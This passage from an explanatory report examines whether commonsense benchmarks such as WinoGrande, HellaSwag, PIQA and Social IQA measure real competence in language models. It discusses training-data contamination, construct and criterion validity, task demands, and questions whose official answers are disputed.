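### Paraphrases that help with other questions

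Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that exposure to some test items can help a model with others too. Comparing scores on copied items with scores on the rest assumes that this does not happen. They studied semantic duplicates, texts that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model.

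They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on new versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88% on both halves, including the half with no duplicates in the training data. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed 500 such duplicates into 10,000 training examples. Three models scored about 10–11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

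The models may have learned to reason about such stories in general, or only how this test's stories work. Spiesberger and colleagues favour the second explanation because Olmo's score on another mystery test didn't change. But Olmo scored close to chance on that test, so the unchanged score is weak evidence that the skill didn't transfer. On short programming tasks, by contrast, training on duplicates also raised the score on a different programming test, from 55% to 67%.

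These experiments don't cover commonsense benchmarks, but they show how *WinoWhat*'s check could miss an effect of exposure. If paraphrases of a few WinoGrande questions helped a model on the whole benchmark, it would do no better on the 22 copied questions than on the rest.

### Memory or familiarity with the subject

Training text can also raise a score without containing anything close to a test item. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared how often individual words occur in a benchmark and in a training corpus. If *Q*(*w*) is the share of word *w* in the benchmark and *P*(*w*) its share in the corpus, their measure is

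$$H(Q,P)=-\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

A lower value means that words common in the benchmark are also common in the corpus. Suppose half the words in a benchmark are "lift" and half are "heavy". If each word makes up 1/8 of the corpus, the value is 3 bits. If "lift" still makes up 1/8 but "heavy" makes up only 1/32, the value is (3 + 5)/2 = 4 bits.

The researchers used the same method to train models from scratch on different corpora. For three large web corpora, the measure correctly ranked the models' scores on all nine tests compared, including HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQA. A corpus of educational pages gave the best scores on school science but the worst on these three commonsense tests, and general text quality can't explain both results.

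They then selected the fifth of one corpus whose words best matched seven benchmarks, and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on it:

| Test | Random documents (%) | Selected documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, used for the selection | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| PIQA, used for the selection | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| Social IQA, not used | 42.8 | 43.3 |

Copied items explain little of this gain. Kim and colleagues removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with the tests, then repeated the selection and training. The average advantage on the seven tests fell from 4.1 points to 3.4.

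A table of word frequencies contains no answers, so these results point to familiarity with the tasks or their phrasing more than memory of test items. Documents that use PIQA's words probably describe more household tasks, and a model may learn facts about those tasks from them. It may also learn how people phrase household instructions, which makes the right option more probable under log-likelihood scoring even if the model learns no new facts about the tasks.

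*Lexical Popularity* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility, since it found that replacing words without changing the meaning made models less accurate. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* found that the link with familiarity holds across many benchmarks. The scores of 32 models on 89 benchmarks could be predicted from how well the models predicted certain words in ordinary text.

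The matches that Emami and colleagues found can also be read both ways. From the sentence about Tom and Melissa, a model might learn that heavy things are hard to lift, or only that "so heavy" describes the object when it follows "couldn't lift". Either lesson would solve the problem about the man and his son, but only the first would help with "The shelf collapsed under the vase because it was so heavy."

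### Answers that stay wrong

When Chizhov and colleagues removed the scenes from HellaSwag, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, the current version of their study, argues that contamination can't be the main reason, because many of the unchanged answers were wrong. A model that had memorised the questions should give the correct ending. Pythia 1B chose the same wrong ending with and without the scene on 39% of questions, and the same correct ending on only 32%.

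This is a good argument about the wrong answers, which more likely come from preferences for certain endings, but a weaker one about the right answers. A model that had memorised a WikiHow article could recognise the true ending without the scene, so its answer would stay the same and be right. For Qwen 2.5 32B, 60% of all answers were unchanged and right and only 12% were unchanged and wrong, so the argument is weaker for the larger model.

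The researchers also checked whether unchanged answers were more common on questions that closely resemble one in HellaSwag's public training set. They found no significant difference, but this check doesn't cover models trained on the validation questions themselves or their source articles.

### Models with closed training data

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* accepts that models with closed training data could still be contaminated. Outsiders can't search those data to find out how many test items they contain, whether the answers are included, or how often each item appears. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported contamination of about 0.9% in a sample of 1,000 WinoGrande items, but nobody outside the company can repeat the search. *WinoWhat* adds that a model may still see test items during later training even if they were missing from its pretraining text.

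Careful developers can miss such items too. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the items in a logic puzzle test in Olmo 3's later training data, although its developers had tried to filter them out. The developers have since corrected the error, which outsiders could find only because the data are public. Closed training sets may contain more paraphrases, since many developers now generate reworded text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that contamination worsened sharply within a month in autumn 2026 and has spread from later training to base models.

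Keeping test questions private prevents exact copies from entering the training data. But the MuSR experiments suggest that training on paraphrases of a benchmark's public questions can still raise scores on its private ones if the two sets are similar.

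## What a benchmark score says about competence

A model that scores 90% on Social IQA has chosen the official answer to nine in ten of the questions, in one format and under one scoring method. That score measures performance, while "the model understands people's motives" is a claim about competence. If the claim is true, the model should also do well with other wordings, in other formats and on new cases. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't settle the claim, because it only measures the same performance more precisely.

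### Construct and criterion validity

Psychologists have the same problem when they test people. They call an ability such as reasoning or common sense a construct because they can't measure it directly, as they can height. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its designers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that go back to a 1955 article by Cronbach and Meehl. Scores on tests of the same construct should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts performance on other tasks that need the same ability.

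With language models, researchers usually check whether two tests rank the models in the same order. If *n* models have ranks on both tests and *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation (without ties) is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. Four of the rank differences are 1 and the other is 0, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

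Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran such checks with 53 models on 56 benchmarks of ability and safety. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other, so these tests don't measure reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. A typical BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it misreads the text.

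A correlation between tests doesn't prove that they measure the same thing. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Larger and better-trained models likewise tend to improve on many tests at once, and Desai and colleagues did not control for this effect. They found that the answer format affects the rankings. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared concept did.

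### How often designers argue for validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences.

| What the article contains | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability tested | 78.2 |
| Evidence for construct validity | 53.4 |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2 |
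| A comparison with people | 32.4 |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2 |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0 |

The reviewers accepted modest evidence for the second row, such as an argument that the design captures what users want. Nearly half of the definitions concern abilities whose meaning researchers dispute. The last row matters for any claim that one model beats another. On a test of 1,000 two-option questions, the scores of two models that both have a true accuracy of 80% will often differ by two percentage points by chance.

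The review leaves out all five of this report's main benchmarks. HellaSwag and Social IQA were published a year before the review's coverage of their conferences begins, WinoGrande and PIQA appeared at a conference it doesn't cover, and COPA is older still. The review's percentages describe common practice in the field and are little evidence of whether a given commonsense test is valid.

### Twenty-three models on eight other tasks

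Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, directly tested the criterion validity of commonsense benchmarks. They ran 23 open models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and PIQA, and on a revised version of each (WinoWhat, GoldenSwag, a filtered Social IQA and a paraphrased PIQA). They then ran the same models on eight other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge. They also used three tests, of grammar, graduate-level science, and mathematics with logic, to control for general ability.

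They measured accuracy and macro-F1. Macro-F1 gives every answer category equal weight, so a model can't score well on it by always choosing the most common label. The table summarises their results. The fourth column covers correlations that remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and the last column shows where commonsense scores helped predict the results of a model family left out of the analysis.

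| Task | What it concerns | Items | Significant correlations | Useful for unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a mistaken character thinks | 192 | Positive | Yes |
| TRIP | Whether a story is physically possible | 100 | Positive | Yes |
| SARC7 | Kinds of sarcasm | 100 | Positive, mainly for accuracy | No |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | None positive | Yes, modestly |
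| Implicature | What a speaker implies | 121 | Negative for macro-F1 | Macro-F1 only |
| Indirect Requests | Hints that ask for something | 64 | None positive, some negative | Macro-F1 only |
| TimeDial | Times in a conversation | 60 | None positive | Accuracy only |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | None positive | No |

Someone who chose a model for one of these tasks by its score on a commonsense benchmark would often choose badly. A model's accuracy rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places on average, compared with 7.7 places if the 23 models were shuffled randomly. About one of the top three models on WinoGrande was also in the top three on a typical task.

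A benchmark's subject was also a poor indicator of which tasks its scores would predict. If Social IQA measured a distinct social ability, its scores should predict performance on tasks about beliefs and feelings better than on tasks about physical events. Across all the benchmarks and tasks, however, scores correlated less strongly when a benchmark and a task shared a subject than when they didn't.

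### WinoGrande and its paraphrase

Most revised benchmarks ranked the models as the originals did, with WinoWhat the exception, and the revisions did not predict performance on the other tasks any better. WinoWhat's correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.351, compared with 0.883 for the original WinoGrande. Gevers and Daelemans, who also worked on WinoWhat, conclude that repairing a dataset doesn't by itself make its scores more useful.

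Models' scores on WinoWhat, the reworded version of WinoGrande, predicted their performance on a different task less well than their original WinoGrande scores did. If cues in the original wording had produced most of the differences between models, rewording should have improved the prediction. The result is therefore some evidence that the original scores track an ability that the models use elsewhere. However, WinoWhat also changed the scoring method, and smaller models score close to chance on it. Both effects add noise to the ranking, which lowers correlations whatever the test measures.

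With 23 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.74 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.883, and roughly −0.07 to 0.67 for one of 0.351. These intervals assume that the models are independent, but models from one family share much of their training, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### What remains after the controls

Scores on the mathematics and logic questions also predicted the false-belief results, although algebra is unlikely to help a model work out what a character thinks. General ability may therefore explain much of the 0.883 correlation. To test this, Gevers and Daelemans removed the part of each score that model size, family and the control tests can predict, then correlated what was left. None of these partial correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests.

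This is weak evidence that no correlation remains. With only 23 models and so many adjustments, a partial correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant, even before the correction. Some estimated correlations stayed large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP. The adjustment may also remove too much, because if larger models have more common sense, controlling for size removes some of the ability in question.

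A different analysis asked whether commonsense scores help to predict a family of models that the researchers had left out. They fitted a regression on five families, predicted the sixth, and repeated this for each family. The measure of success compares the prediction errors with the errors from giving every model the average score *ȳ*:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

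A perfect prediction scores 1, predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. For accuracy on the false-belief task, size and the control tests alone scored −0.283, and adding commonsense scores raised this to 0.483. For TRIP, the same addition raised the score from 0.040 to 0.451. The false-belief gain looks larger mainly because the starting prediction was so bad. In both tasks, the best prediction still left more than half of the squared error. It was also chosen from three combinations of original and revised benchmarks, which slightly inflates its score.

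Gevers and Daelemans suggest that false beliefs and TRIP are predictable because, like the benchmarks, they require the model to pick the option consistent with a described situation. The shared format may also contribute. The researchers scored all the tasks by log-likelihood, so a model whose probabilities suit this method scores higher on both the benchmarks and the tasks being predicted.

Tasks with few questions can also produce low correlations when the true relationship is strong. With 31 questions, the score of a model whose true accuracy is 50% has a standard error of 9 points. If the models' true accuracies on CEI also have a standard deviation of about 9 points, half of the variance in the scores is noise. Even a benchmark that ranked the models' true ability perfectly would then show a correlation of only about √0.5 = 0.71. The low correlations for CEI, TimeDial and Indirect Requests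 are therefore weak evidence against criterion validity. The negative correlations for Implicature are harder to explain by noise, because noise pulls correlations towards zero.

All 23 models date from 2022 to 2024, and nine belong to the older Pythia and OPT families. They range widely in ability, which makes correlations easier to find. The best models of late 2026 score close together near the top of many easy tests, so the study doesn't establish whether a two-point difference between them predicts anything.

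### Abilities that a score hides

A low score can also mislead. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a post by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, gives an example from infant research. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know the toy still exists. Later researchers argued that the babies may know this but forget the toy or lack the coordination to reach it.

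Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call such obstacles task demands. They tested 13 open models with two methods for each ability. To test grammar, for instance, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to a correct and an incorrect sentence, and also asked the model which of the two was more correct. The question adds a demand because the model has to interpret it and connect the sentences to the labels "1" and "2". The Pythia and OLMo models barely beat chance when asked the question, but did better when their probabilities were compared.

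Hu and Frank expected extra demands to hurt weaker models most. They measured the gap between performance with and without those demands in log odds, where the odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. In an invented example, a small model that falls from 80% to 50% has a gap of ln 4 − ln 1 = 1.39, and a large one that falls from 95% to 90% has a gap of ln 19 − ln 9 = 0.75. The gap shrank significantly as model size increased for grammar and for number puzzles, and a similar gap in log-probabilities shrank for predicting the last word of a passage. The trend was not significant for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer.

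A benchmark that adds demands can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size, when smaller models already had some of it. Removing demands can also distort results. Hu and Frank acknowledge that offering a fixed set of answers can introduce artefacts, so an easier format may reveal an ability or give the model a cue to the answer.

### One model, six set-ups

Changing the set-up had a large effect on scores for the Winograd sentences in the SuperGLUE language tests. Each question marks a pronoun and one noun and asks whether they refer to the same thing. A BERT baseline scored 64%, the same as always giving the most common answer. RoBERTa later scored 89%, but its developers had also changed the task. Their program found the other nouns in the sentence, and RoBERTa chose among all the nouns using the word-prediction layer it had learned in pretraining. The baseline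 had used a new, untrained layer.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, fine-tuned the models 60 times under each of six set-ups that change the old task into the new one step by step. Moving from the first set-up to the last raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the validation questions by 21.1% and BERT's by 10.5%. They attribute much of the jump in leaderboard scores to the set-up and urge benchmark designers to fix such choices in advance.

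Their result gives as much reason to doubt the low score as the high one. BERT had usable information about these pronouns in 2019, but the baseline failed to elicit it. When Liu and colleagues combined RoBERTa's five best runs, the old set-up reached 80% on the test questions and the new one 86%. The old set-up seems to have made good runs rare but not impossible. The test has only 146 questions, so the six-point difference is about nine questions.

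### Questions with a disputed answer

A model with good judgement also loses points where the official answer is doubtful. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, sampled 125 questions each from Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. Five people rated each option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) without seeing the other options. One Social IQA question is about how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. The average ratings were 4.8 for "proud", 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished", but "proud" isn't the official answer.

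In 22.4% of the questions, the option with the highest rating was not the official answer. That doesn't make all of those official answers wrong. When people saw the options side by side, most chose the official answer in more than 87% of all questions, perhaps because comparing the options shows what the question writer had in mind.

| | Social IQA, disputed (%) | Social IQA, other (%) | CommonsenseQA, disputed (%) | CommonsenseQA, other (%) |
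|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority) | 71.2 | 94.4 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 89.9 | 59.3 | 92.0 |
| Average of nine models | 53.8 | 84.1 | 63.4 | 82.8 |

GPT-4's score on the Social IQA sample rises from 81.7% to 89.9% when the disputed questions are removed. Palta and colleagues say that models lose more than people on these questions, which is true of Social IQA but not of CommonsenseQA, where the average model loses 19 points and people lose 22. Neither difference is precise, because each benchmark has only 28 disputed questions.

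### Disagreement about what is obvious

Palta and colleagues still assume that one option is best if enough people rate it. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) question this assumption in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They used ratings of 4,407 statements from 2,046 people, with about 23 people rating each statement. Each person said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed.

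A person's or model's score is the geometric mean, √(*ca*), of how often they agree with the majority (*c*) and how often they correctly predict what the majority thinks (*a*). Someone with 64% and 81% therefore scores 72%. Of 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and much smaller model, did about as well as GPT-4.

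This measures how much a model agrees with a particular group of people, which is different from knowing that a trophy must be smaller than the suitcase it fits in. Nearly two thirds of the statements are opinions, and many are proverbs. Almost all the models scored better on facts and on the physical world. The low ranks are therefore compatible with the high scores on PIQA and don't show that the models lack everyday physical knowledge.

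The researchers also scored each statement by how widely people share it. Scores from two random halves of the participants had a correlation of 0.60, while the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with those of the full group. Part of the disagreement between the halves is probably noise, since each half supplies only about 12 ratings per statement. Even so, people's answers do vary, and a single "human performance" figure doesn't show this. For questions about motives and feelings, a model that misses the official answer may agree with a large minority of people.

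### Shortcuts as a case against common sense

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, long-standing critics of claims about machine common sense, wrote in a 2015 review that human-level performance requires knowledge of "time, space, physical interactions, people, and so on" (quoted in Kejriwal and Shen, 2020, *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*). The best argument for doubting that a benchmark demonstrates such knowledge is that its designers may have wrongly assumed that nothing else could produce a high score. The Winograd test was supposed to be evidence of common sense on this assumption. Once researchers find that a model can answer many of the sentences with both candidates deleted, even a high score no longer supports that inference.

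Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Marcus, add that the answers are easy to mark, but it is harder to judge whether a sentence meets the test's rules. For instance, the rules exclude sentences that can be solved using simple word frequencies, but don't specify which texts to count the words in.

The argument from shortcuts is a strong reason not to infer competence from a high score, but a much weaker reason to conclude that the competence is missing. A model that can use a cue may also know the relevant fact. To argue that a model lacks an ability, critics need cases where it fails even though the format is familiar and people succeed.

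### Language and thought

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal linguistic competence from functional competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. For example, the verb in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" has to match "dogs", not "bedroom". Functional competence is the use of language in the world, which also draws on reasoning, world knowledge, a grasp of situations and social understanding.

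Mahowald and colleagues' main evidence for separating language from thought comes from the brain. The areas that respond when people read or hear sentences don't respond when they do arithmetic, follow logical arguments or think about other people's mental states. Some people who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still play chess and reason about causes. Mahowald and colleagues infer that fluent language can accompany poor thinking, so the quality of one doesn't prove the quality of the other. They judged models up to GPT-4 close to human level in formal competence in English, but uneven in reasoning and other kinds of thinking.

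The distinction fits many experimental findings on transformers. BERT could represent subjects and objects without using them when classifying whether one sentence implies another. A Winograd schema requires both kinds of competence, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one failed.

But a separation in the brain doesn't imply one in a transformer, which learns grammar and facts together from the same text. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether models separate the two kinds of mechanism, and notes that if they don't, they may need new designs or training methods to do so. The judgement that functional competence is uneven also needs updating, because the best models of late 2026 rarely miss one of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* on a single try.

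### Fair comparisons with people

Other researchers call for "species-fair" comparisons between people and models, an idea Hu and Frank trace to Chaz Firestone (2020) and Andrew Lampinen (2023). People use rules of thumb too. They often get the question about the soup wrong, and crowd workers made many mistakes on the sentence pairs that exposed BERT's reliance on word overlap. Nobody concludes from these mistakes that people lack common sense or can't understand English. If we treat the same errors as lapses in performance in people but as missing competence in models, we assume the difference that the comparison is meant to test.

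A fair comparison gives both sides comparable instructions, practice and materials. These can affect scores a lot. In *HellaSwag-Pro*, open models did much better when they had seen solved examples and could write out their reasoning.

A fair comparison can also show models doing worse than people. People had no trouble with the altered questions in *HellaSwag-Pro*, while even GPT-4o did clearly worse on them. An appeal to task demands is useful when someone identifies the demand, removes it and finds that the model then succeeds, as Hu and Frank did with grammar, but it explains nothing if it can excuse any failure.

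### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell published principles for such tests in *AI Magazine* in 2026. She asks researchers to watch for their tendency to see human traits in machines, run control experiments to test other explanations, vary the test items, study how a system reaches its answers, separate performance from competence, and analyse failures and publish negative results.

Her main example of a control experiment is a response to a 2007 study in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Most babies then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful behaviour. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helpful scenes. When they moved the bounce to the other scenes, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original team objected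 that the new scenes made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

The bounce is an artefact in the sense used here, and finding it required doubting the first explanation. The objection also mattered, because a control experiment can itself be faulty. Several studies of rewording need the same scrutiny because they changed the scoring or the difficulty along with the wording.

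Mitchell's group applied her principle about mechanisms to visual puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of colours into another. When AI models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the text version, some models relied on the numbers that stood for colours, which have no meaning in the puzzle. With images, the models sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid. Accuracy alone overstated the models' grasp of the rules when the puzzles were presented as text and understated it when they were presented as images.

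A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. But the rules almost always matched the grids the models produced, including the wrong ones, which makes the rules more credible.

### Reading a single score

In Kejriwal and Shen's study, RoBERTa scored 83.5% on HellaSwag after fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training questions. Chance is 25%. With 10,042 questions, luck accounts for less than one point either way, so RoBERTa can reliably pick the official ending in questions made in the same way. Each further test would support a different conclusion:

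| Further test | Possible result | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test on the endings without the scenes | Far above 25% | The endings give many answers away, but RoBERTa may not depend on this |
| Give the same endings with scenes that make another one right | RoBERTa changes its answer correctly | It uses the scene in these questions |
| Reword the scenes, with the same scoring | RoBERTa's score falls and people's doesn't | Its success depends partly on the wording |
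| Write new questions of equal difficulty after training | The score stays the same | Memory of the old questions doesn't explain it |
| Change the internal vectors for one relation in the scene | The answer changes as predicted | RoBERTa uses that relation in the questions tested |
| Compare many models on other tasks about everyday events | HellaSwag scores predict the results beyond general ability | The score has criterion validity for those tasks |

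Kejriwal and Shen also fine-tuned RoBERTa on other benchmarks and tested it on HellaSwag. It scored 60.4% after training on Social IQA and 56.4% after training on PIQA, compared with about 83% after training on HellaSwag itself. They interpret such drops as a failure to generalise. But 60.4% is 35 points above chance, compared with 58 points after training on HellaSwag, so about three fifths of the advantage doesn't require HellaSwag's training questions.

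The other two fifths could come from cues in those questions, practice with the format, or learning how everyday scenes continue. Even the part that carries over might not reflect understanding of the scenes, because a good language model can reject some of HellaSwag's clumsy endings without training on them. Retesting the model trained on Social IQA after removing the scenes from the test questions would measure how much of its 60.4% it can reach from the endings alone.
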